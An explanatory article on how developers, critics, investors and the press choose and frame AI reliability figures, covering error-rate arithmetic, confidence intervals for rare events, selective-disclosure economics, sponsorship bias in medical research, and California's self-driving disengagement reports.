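# Commercial incentives and the framing of AI reliability statistics

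## What a reliability figure is made of

A reliability figure is any published number for how often a system fails or succeeds, such as an error rate, an accuracy score or the number of miles a driverless car covers between crashes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish such figures to show that their products work, and critics publish them to argue otherwise. Both can do this with accurate numbers, because the same record of failures can produce many different figures and each side chooses which to publish.

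An invented example shows how much room there is for choice. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city, with these records for its first two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 4 million |
| Crashes of any kind | 20 | 40 |
| Crashes that injured someone | 1 | 6 |

If a robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes in one year and 40 the next, while its mileage grows from 1 million to 4 million, a newspaper could accurately report that crashes doubled, and the company could accurately report that its crash rate halved, from 20 per million miles to 10. The company's comparison is fairer, since a fleet that drives four times as far can have more crashes even if it drives more carefully. But the company also chose which crashes to count. If it had counted only those that injured someone, its rate would have risen from 1 per million miles to 1.5.

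Several groups produce and pass on figures like these. Developers build and sell the systems, and they hold most of the raw records. Investors fund developers and look to reliability figures for signs that a product will sell. Critics, including academic researchers, safety campaigners and rival firms, publish their own figures or rework the developers'. The press reports these figures to the public, often only in a headline. Regulators decide which failures companies must report, and some can punish false claims. Any of these groups can engage in motivated framing, which means choosing or presenting a figure because it supports a conclusion that benefits them, whether or not the figure is false.

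### The parts of a figure

Most reliability figures come down to one division:

rate = events / exposure

A reliability figure divides the number of failures (events) by the amount of use over which they were counted (exposure). *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, estimates the failure rate of self-driving cars as failures divided by miles. To interpret the result, a reader also needs to know the conditions of use, the baseline, the uncertainty and the date.

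The event definition specifies what counts as a failure. Google's test fleet had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock. Seven of them were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle department, two injured someone, and nobody died. The fleet's rate per million miles was therefore 8.5 for all crashes, 3.1 for crashes that had to be reported, 1.5 for crashes with injuries, and zero for fatal crashes.

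Severity causes similar trouble for AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same kind of event. Most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes, so a combined rate mostly describes the benign ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows when it does. They also keep this safety score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

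A reliability figure depends on the unit used to measure exposure. Analysts can count transport deaths per journey, per hour or per kilometre, and flying looks safer per kilometre than per journey because flights are long. For AI products, the units include answers, tasks, users and days. Outsiders sometimes lack the exposure data they need to calculate a rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research body IIHS, notes that US rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles driven.

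Conditions of use are the circumstances in which a system did or did not fail. A car that has driven only on dry suburban streets has no record in snow. To test agents under varied conditions, Rabanser and colleagues rerun the same tasks with reworded instructions, rearranged data or simulated tool faults, since an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan". Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define to include robustness to such changes.

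The baseline is the person, product or fleet that the system is compared with. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for US drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, while an estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382. Using the higher figure makes any machine look about twice as good, which is fair only if the machine's own record includes every minor crash rather than just those reported to the police. Leaving out motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the overall one, lowers the human rate and so makes it harder for the machine to compare well.

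A figure's date matters more for software than for most products, because developers keep replacing the software. A failure rate from two years ago may describe a version that nobody runs any more. Small counts increase uncertainty, which has its own heading below because it takes longer to explain.

### The same change in different units

If an improvement cuts failures from 2 per 1,000 uses to 1 per 1,000, the failure rate falls by half in relative terms and by 0.1 percentage points in absolute terms. People in medicine have argued for decades about which kind of figure to use. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, which can be described as cutting the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25% or as preventing one death per 1,000 women.

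A reader who has only the relative figure must guess the starting point. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how well people do this with a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When the researchers asked 189 readers of the first version for the absolute risks, 97% got the numbers wrong. The median guesses, 17 and 9, were close only because individual errors cancelled out. The participants were volunteers who had reached the end of the article, and they were older and better educated than the general public, so the result may not apply exactly to other readers.

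Absolute numbers can sound more alarming than percentages, as Farmer and colleagues note in comparing "unemployment rises by 18,000" with "unemployment rises by 0.1%". An AI service that answers a million questions a day with an error rate of 0.5% gives 5,000 wrong answers daily, but a critic who quotes only the 5,000 omits how many questions the service answered. The safest practice is to give the rate before and after a change, along with the amount of use.

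The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy, but the same improvement can look much larger when it is reported as a drop in errors. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% is only half a percentage point, which sounds as if the product has stopped improving, yet errors have fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The error rate is more useful to someone who has to find and fix the errors, because half as many errors means half the work.

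### From one step to a whole task

Reliability per step can be far higher than reliability per task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, its chance of finishing the task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A developer who quotes the 99% figure and a critic who says the agent fails at nearly four tasks in ten are both telling the truth.

The same arithmetic also supports optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a job can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the chosen success rate, the length in steps is about ln(s) / ln(p). An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step job. A gain that looks trivial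 on a test of single steps therefore doubles the length of job the agent can manage, which the paper offers as a reason why further investment might pay.

A reliability figure depends partly on the success rate chosen as the threshold. The evaluation group METR popularised the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculates that if the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, the horizon for 80% success is about a third as long. On that assumption, an agent with a three-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about one hour at 80%.

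All these calculations assume that each step carries the same risk, that failures are independent, and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes. Experiments contradict at least the first assumption. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and accuracy per step fell as the task went on. This was partly because the models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in their context, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open models, with preregistered analysis. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. Accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overstate accuracy on long ones.

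Other factors have the opposite effect. Agents sometimes correct themselves, and jobs differ in difficulty, which matters more than one might expect. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy, with 99.9% success at each step, and half are hard, with 90%. The average is about 95% per step, and multiplying that average over 50 steps predicts that the agent will finish fewer than one job in ten. It would actually finish about 95% of the easy jobs and almost none of the hard ones, or 48% overall. If the jobs were 100 steps long, the overall figure would fall only to 45%. Anyone looking at the totals might conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as a job goes on, although its risk per step stays constant within each job. Zhao proves more generally that a curve of success against task length cannot, by itself, show that the risk declines within a task, though Ord and others had more recently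 read such curves that way.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The figure of 0.61 shows how large the gap between per-step and whole-task reliability can be, but it can't replace running whole tasks and counting how many succeed.

### Small counts and clean records

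Serious failures are rare, so a figure about them may rest on a handful of events, and that number can easily double or halve by chance. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. For rare events, statisticians usually start from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events to expect when they happen independently at a constant average rate.

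The usual 95% interval for a rate is calculated from the number of events observed, k. The lower limit is the average count at which k or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average count at which k or fewer would. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives the interval for the rate. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Ten relapses in 20 patient-years and 50 relapses in 100 patient-years both give a rate of 0.50 a year, but the interval is 0.24 to 0.92 for the first and 0.37 to 0.66 for the second. For counts above about 30, the limits before division are close to k plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of k.

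For the invented taxis, this method gives an injury-crash rate between 0.03 and 5.6 per million miles in the first year and between 0.55 and 3.3 in the second. The apparent rise of 50% could easily be due to chance. The fall in the rate for crashes of all kinds, from between 12 and 31 per million miles to between 7 and 14, is less likely to be.

Even these intervals can be too narrow. Akaishi and colleagues warn that the Poisson method fits badly when event counts vary more than it assumes, as they would if one faulty software update caused five crashes in a week.

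A record with no events can still be used to estimate an upper bound on the event rate. If m events are expected on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which is 5% when m is about 3. The upper 95% bound on the rate is therefore about 3 / exposure, which is known as the "rule of three". Google's fleet had no deaths in 1.3 million miles, so the bound was about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate of 1.09. The bound was that high because 1.3 million miles were far too few to measure the death rate, not because the cars were likely to be that deadly.

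Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide, advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough a study's methods for detecting harm were, as well as how many patients it included and for how long. A company that learns of its chatbot's errors only from customer complaints will miss every error that no customer noticed, and the rule of three cannot correct for that.

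### False, misleading and misused figures

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks how officials and politicians use numbers, defines when a true statement is misleading in *A new definition*. The test is whether someone uses statistics to make an accurate statement that the wider evidence would not support. In OSR's example, interest rates fell from March to April but were still higher than at the start of the year. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct. "Interest rates are falling" could be misleading because it rests on a single month, and "Interest rates are at an all time low" is wrong.

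The taxi headlines fit the same scheme. "Crashes double" is correct as a count, but it misleads if the newspaper uses it as evidence that the taxis have become more dangerous per mile. "Our taxis have stopped crashing" would be false.

OSR considered making the speaker's intention part of its test but decided against it, because intention is hard to establish and arguing about it causes needless controversy. The same reasoning applies to AI. A developer's wish to sell and a critic's wish to be proved right are both good reasons to check their figures, but neither makes a figure wrong. The check has to cover the events, the exposure and the figure's other components.

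A carefully published figure can still be misread. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), from the US road safety agency, summarises an investigation of 5,470 crashes. In 94% of them, investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver. The agency defined this as the last failure in the chain of events before the crash, and warned readers not to treat it as the cause or as a finding of fault. Many did so anyway. Fortune (2016) reported that human error "is the cause of 94% of car crashes", and Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) traces the misreading as far up as the US transportation secretary of the time. The misreading suits companies that sell driverless cars, since it suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all crashes. But Kalra and Paddock made it too, citing NHTSA for the claim that human errors cause more than 90 percent of crashes. RAND, which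 published their report, sold no cars, and the report's main finding was awkward for the companies selling driverless ones.

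## Why interested parties select figures, and why audiences do not correct for it

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable true results and withholding the others. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. According to the first models, it shouldn't work, because customers can treat a missing figure as a bad one. Later research helps explain why it often works anyway.

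### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a merchant who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The merchant may leave the number off the label but can't lie about it, because buyers will count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label gives no number, they should assume that the box is empty.

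The same reasoning applies to AI products. Suppose four companies sell transcription programs, for which buyers would pay $10, $20, $30 and $40 if they knew how accurate each one was. Each company can publish or withhold its test results. Buyers know the four values but not which program has which value.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers offer every company the average, $25. The $40 company can get more by publishing, so it does.
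2. The three silent companies are now worth $20 on average, so the $30 company publishes.
3. The remaining two are worth $15 on average, so the $20 company publishes.
4. Only the $10 company is still silent. Buyers can work out what its silence means, so it gains nothing by withholding its results.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, his best strategy is to disclose everything.

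Where buyers can't check quality even after the sale, a warranty can serve a similar purpose. Grossman points out that a car's build quality is hard to measure but a breakdown is easy to observe. A seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdowns therefore gives buyers a reason to doubt the car.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the seller has the evidence, buyers know the seller has it, disclosure and checking cost nothing, and buyers draw the right conclusion when the seller stays silent. If real markets met these assumptions, a law against lying would be enough, and a law that forced companies to publish their failure rates would add nothing.

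### Where the argument breaks down

Buyers often don't know whether a company has any evidence to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. One explanation, given in Jiang's (2025) Duke University lecture slides, *Module 4*, is that a manager with bad news can appear to have no news.

Suppose there are eight transcription companies, two at each of the four quality levels, and one company in each pair has never tested its software. The four untested companies have nothing to publish and are worth $25 on average. If the tested $10 and $20 companies also stay silent, the six silent companies are worth $130 in total, an average of about $21.67. That is more than either tested company would get by publishing, so both stay silent. The $20 company would have a reason to publish only if fewer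 than a third of all companies were untested.

Jiang gives a general formula for the quality level y below which a company with evidence withholds it:

p(µ − y) = (1 − p) × A(y)

p is the chance that a company has no evidence, and µ is the average quality. A(y) is the area, up to y, under the curve showing the share of companies below each quality level. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, then µ is 50 and A(y) is y²/200. If half the companies are untested, those with evidence stay silent when their quality is below about 41. If only one in ten is untested, the threshold is still about 24, so nearly a quarter of companies with results can benefit from hiding them.

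The more certain the audience is that evidence exists, the less a company gains by withholding it. A customer who knows that a developer ran a test can hold the missing result against the developer, which is one argument for making developers announce tests before they run them. Jiang also notes that firms are more likely to reveal bad news after other sources, such as other firms in the industry, have reported bad news.

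Disclosure can also be costly, for example because detailed results may help competitors. In a 1983 model by Verrecchia, which Jiang also explains, a company publishes only if its quality is above a level x, where x minus the cost of publishing equals the average quality of the companies below x. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is x/2, so x is twice the cost. A cost of 10 therefore keeps every company below 20 silent, even if buyers are as sceptical as they should be. Buyers can't tell a silent company with terrible results from one whose results just weren't worth the cost of publishing.

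Another problem is that most AI systems have many possible reliability figures. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the salesman's facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. This buyer isn't fooled, because the buyer knows how many facts there are and assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. Milgrom suggested that a more realistic model might make the number of facts uncertain, but did not explore it.

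Outsiders rarely know how many reliability figures a company could have chosen from. With three event definitions, two units of exposure, two baselines and two time periods, it can calculate 24 different figures from one set of records, but a headline has room for only one. A critic with the same records could calculate the same 24 and publish the worst.

Finally, audiences may not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which senders could choose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated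 feedback.

A little excess trust is enough to stop the unravelling. In the example of the four companies that all have test results, if buyers carelessly pay $22 for software from any company that publishes nothing, the $10 and $20 companies do better by staying silent, and their customers pay $22 for software worth $15 on average. Customers who buy often may learn from this. Newspaper readers have less chance to, because someone who reads that a chatbot is 98% accurate seldom finds out which figures the company left out.

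However, a company that withholds a figure is not always hiding a bad one. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants disclosed theirs to stand out from those below. A well-known AI developer might likewise feel no need to publish a good result.

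### When a selected figure can still inform

A figure chosen because it was favourable can still contain useful information. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who collects many observations and shows an evaluator only the highest ones. In some conditions, the evaluator makes better decisions with these than with the same number of observations picked at random.

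Suppose a company tests a diagnostic tool in ten hospitals and publishes only the best result. The tool's true accuracy is the same everywhere, but chance moves each measurement up or down. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of the ten results will be about 1.54 points too high on average. A reader who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract 1.54. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of only about 0.59 points, against 1 point for a hospital picked at random, because extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution and the best of ten results therefore varies less than a single result.

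The conclusion reverses for some other kinds of error. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very large overestimates are more common, the best result is more likely to be a fluke. In the hospital example, the best result would have a standard deviation of about 1.24 points, so the reader would be better off with the result from a random hospital. Di Tillio and colleagues also identify a borderline case, the Gumbel distribution, in which selection raises the result without changing how informative it is.

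Even in the favourable case, the reader would learn more from all ten results, whose average would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 points. To correct for selection, the reader also has to know how many results the company chose from. The best of three is about 0.85 points too high on average, and the best of thirty about 2.04 points. A reader who sees only "our best result" can't tell which correction to make. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about the number of results tends to harm the evaluator, although a selected sample can still sometimes be better than a random one. Choosing the best of many benchmark runs raises the same problem.

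One argument against banning selection altogether is that a researcher who can select has a stronger incentive to collect data. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator can sometimes benefit from allowing selection for this reason. Requiring companies to state how many measurements they had taken would address the uncertainty without a ban.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of an earlier model by the same economists. Participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always benefited from the ability to manipulate the sample, even where the theory predicted that they would lose. Evaluators benefited when they were neutral or leaned towards approval, and lost when they leaned against it. In both this experiment and the one by Jin and colleagues, the people who chose what to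 show seem to have done better at their task than the people who had to interpret what they were shown.

### Who gains from which figure

The basic models have one seller and one buyer. Public arguments about AI involve many more groups, and several of them gain when a system looks unreliable.

| Group | Gains when a system looks reliable | Gains when a system looks unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, permits and funding | Sales, if the system is a rival's or their own older version |
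| Investors | Higher prices for shares they own | Profits for short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall |
| Rival firms | More public trust in the whole industry | Customers who switch to them |
| Vendors of testing or detection tools | Sales, if the system is their own tool | Demand for tools that find the failures |
| Consultancies | Contracts to introduce AI | Contracts to rescue failing projects |
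| Injury lawyers | Stronger defences for companies they represent | More claims, and stronger ones, for injured clients |
| Campaigners | Support for faster approval | Support for tighter rules, and donations |
| Authors of studies | Attention for a breakthrough | Attention for a surprising failure |
| The press | Readers for stories of progress | Readers for stories of danger |

Many groups appear in both columns, so the type of organisation that published a figure doesn't always show which way the figure might be biased. For instance, a company that sells software for detecting chatbot errors benefits from a high error rate for chatbots and a low one for its detector. The same figure can also serve several audiences. Tesla, for example, has presented safety figures to investors as well as to drivers. Auditors have interests too, especially when the company they are checking pays them.

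Some of these interests are public. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs people who helped write several studies comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, and the studies list their affiliation. Among the critics, Dan O'Dowd founded the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. He also runs Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. Readers who know about these interests still can't tell from them which other figures each source could have published.

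Milgrom asked how well an adversary system, like the one used in courts, informs the person who has to decide. If developers and their critics had the same records, each could publish what the other left out. But developers hold most of the records, so critics often have to rely on failures that reached the news, user complaints or their own tests. As a result, critics have more trouble correcting a flattering figure, and their own figures are easier to dispute.

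### Sponsorship and conclusions in medicine

Medicine has the most extensive evidence on whether the source of funding affects what studies conclude. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, compares manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The review combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

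Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that some of the bias came from how authors described their findings. The evidence was too weak to show a difference in results about harm.

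On standard quality checks, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks couldn't explain the industry bias. Sponsors can influence a result in other ways, including through how they frame the question, design the study and analyse the data. Choosing the event definition and baseline for a reliability figure can have a similar effect. An AI company could run a careful, accurate test and still get a flattering result by comparing its product with a weak competitor.

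Companies choose which studies to sponsor and may prefer trials of products they already expect to work, which could account for some of the difference between sponsored and other studies. The pattern also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. In nutrition, a systematic review that Aaron Carroll discusses in *It's the systematic review everyone who writes about food has been waiting for* found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

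Research on drinks points more strongly towards bias. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications about milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the 35 intervention studies, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

There seems to be no comparable review of AI evaluations. Sponsorship bias is easier to study in medicine because most clinical trial reports declare who paid for the trial, and trials within a field are often similar enough to combine. AI evaluations differ widely in their tasks and scoring, and a developer may support one by providing free access to a model instead of money. The medical findings give reason to look for sponsorship bias in AI evaluations, but they can't show how large it is.

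### Exaggeration in press releases

The publicity for Lundh and colleagues' review described the evidence as stronger than the review did. In *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), the senior author, Lisa Bero, describes the review as "providing definitive evidence" that drug company funding biases results and conclusions. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

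People often blame journalists when a scientific claim grows stronger on its way to the public. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines where the change happens. It compares 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. A statement counts as exaggerated if it goes further than the journal article.

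The researchers measured three kinds of exaggeration, and each appeared in a third or more of the press releases. When a press release exaggerated, the news coverage usually did too.

| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
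| Claiming a cause when the study found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals or cells to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures don't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since journalists and press officers could both have misread the same article. The journal articles might themselves have been exaggerated or too cautious. But scientists usually help draft press releases and approve them, and Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists. University researchers and their employers compete for attention even when they have no product to sell.

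Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Press releases with caveats did not get less coverage either, although few included any. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, later found broadly similar results for press releases from scientific journals.

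Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the university study using 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. For causal claims, 82% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did and 16% when it did not, nearly the same as in the original study. The link also held for claims about humans based on research in other animals, but it disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their measure of advice may have been at fault, because it counted sensible additions, such as a warning not to eat too much chocolate, as exaggeration.

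They again found no clear effect on news coverage. However, they cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news (1.02 to 2.04), so it is too early to say that exaggeration never helps a release get coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that overstated causal claims became less common after the original research, although the timing alone doesn't show that the research caused the decline.

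## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

One remedy for selective disclosure is to make every company report the same thing. California did this with self-driving cars from 2014 until 2026. Companies that tested them on public roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how far the cars had driven themselves and how often control had switched from the automated system to a human driver, which is called a disengagement. Companies could no longer keep quiet about a bad year, but they still had a lot of influence over which disengagements counted and which roads the cars drove on.

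### What companies had to report

A switch to manual driving counted as a disengagement if the automated technology had failed, or if the test driver had to take control immediately to keep the car safe. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, adds that for driverless cars, deactivating the technology also counted if safety required it. Companies had to count disengagements and describe the circumstances of each one.

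The rule applied to companies with testing permits, but new permit holders had extra time to file. When the 2017 reports came out, 50 companies had permits but only 20 had to file, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the industry. The others had received their permits too recently.

The reports left out a lot of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the last set, they excluded simulations, private roads, other states, and systems below Level 3, which need constant human supervision. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements in driverless services that ran under a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. This gap grew as the technology matured. Test cars covered just over 9 million miles in the final reporting year. Waymo, which had a deployment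 permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly paper, and there are no disengagement figures for whatever part of that was commercial service.

The best-known figure, "miles per disengagement", was a company's reported miles divided by its reported disengagements. According to The Drive, Waymo reported 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles for 2017, or about one every 5,600 miles. Journalists and analysts calculated the figure for each company and ranked the results, although the DMV said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

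The calculation can give odd results for small fleets. Tesla held a testing permit, but for 2019 it reported only one 12-mile drive, with no disengagements, according to Claims Journal. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one disengagement every four miles.

### Where discretion entered

In November 2017, Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, gave journalists rides through San Francisco. One car waited more than a minute behind a taco truck that was serving customers. The driver then took over to get the car moving, not because of any danger, according to CleanTechnica's *Taco Truck Stumps GM/Cruise Self-Driving Car During San Francisco Media Demonstrations* (2017), which drew on a Reuters report. Wired described a similar takeover behind a bus, and a Morgan Stanley research letter described two more later that week. The car industry analyst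 Edward Niedermeyer pointed out in Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* that none of these four takeovers appeared in Cruise's filing for 2017.

Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* found a fifth case. On November 22, a Cruise car was on a crosswalk when the light turned red, and its driver took over to avoid blocking the crossing. Cruise told Jalopnik that companies had to report disengagements only if they happened for immediate safety or because of a system failure, and that neither applied here.

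Cruise gave that explanation for the crosswalk incident, but it would also cover the taco truck. The explanation is defensible, since a stationary car may be in no danger and might eventually have moved on its own. But Niedermeyer asked how long a car could sit motionless on a public road before this counted as a failure, and the legal definition didn't specify.

Cruise reported 105 disengagements in about 132,000 miles for 2017. Adding the five missing takeovers would have raised the annual total by only 5%, but it would have more than doubled the November figure, which Cruise had reported as four. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* quotes a Cruise spokesperson who cited the company's disengagement rate "in November 2017 alone" as evidence of rapid improvement.

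These five were only the takeovers that outsiders happened to see. For November 2016, Cruise reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco and declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. Jalopnik cites an earlier report by The Information, in which someone involved in the testing said a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements in a few dozen miles. That would be about one every ten miles, compared with one every 380 in the filing. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but even if the true rate was a tenth as high, the filing left out most of the takeovers.

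Other companies used different criteria for which takeovers to count. Nissan did not count those at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia did. According to *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a commentary on the 2020 filings, each team had its own definition by then, so a company with few miles per disengagement might have had an immature system or just reported every small problem.

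Companies could also affect how many disengagements occurred through their instructions to test drivers. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites an analysis of filings up to 2020 in which test drivers had initiated 80% of disengagements, some as a precaution. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will have safer tests but a worse disengagement rate. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before leading the rival firm Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by this rate gave drivers an "odd incentive", because they would feel pressure not to intervene.

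Companies also chose where to test. Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 2017 miles in San Francisco, where traffic is dense, while Waymo tested in suburbs and on freeways as well. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, argued in 2020 that the metric pushed companies towards easier roads, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. That incentive is real, although the argument suited Cruise, whose roads were among the hardest. It's less clear which roads are easy for a machine. Ward describes a study of filings up to 2018 in which automated systems were less likely to disengage on ordinary streets than on freeways.

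The written explanations could have helped readers adjust for some of this, but many were too vague. According to Consumer Watchdog, the DMV asked eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise and Baidu, to clarify their 2017 reports. The problem persisted in the reports for 2023. Each company tended to reuse its own templates, so Ward found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagements.

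### Baidu, Waymo and the 2019 ranking

Baidu, a Chinese search company that was testing four cars in California, ranked first in miles per disengagement in the 2019 reports. It beat Waymo, which had 153 cars there and had usually come first. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported the mileage and rates. The intervals below use the Poisson method described earlier.

| | Baidu | Waymo |
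|---|---|---|
| Miles | 108,300 | 1.45 million |
| Disengagements | 6 | About 110 |
| Miles per disengagement | 18,050 | 13,219 |
| 95% confidence interval (miles) | 8,300 to 49,000 | 11,000 to 16,000 |

Waymo's interval falls entirely within Baidu's, so the data did not establish that Baidu was ahead. At Waymo's rate, Baidu's cars would have had about eight disengagements in 108,300 miles, and chance alone would have produced six or fewer about 29% of the time. Three more disengagements in the year would have put Baidu behind Waymo, and a slightly stricter reading of the legal definition or one nervous test driver could have added that many.

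Disengagement rates vary more by chance for small fleets, so when a ranking includes many companies, the one at the top is likely to be a small fleet that had a lucky year. Those with unlucky years end up near the bottom, where fewer people notice them.

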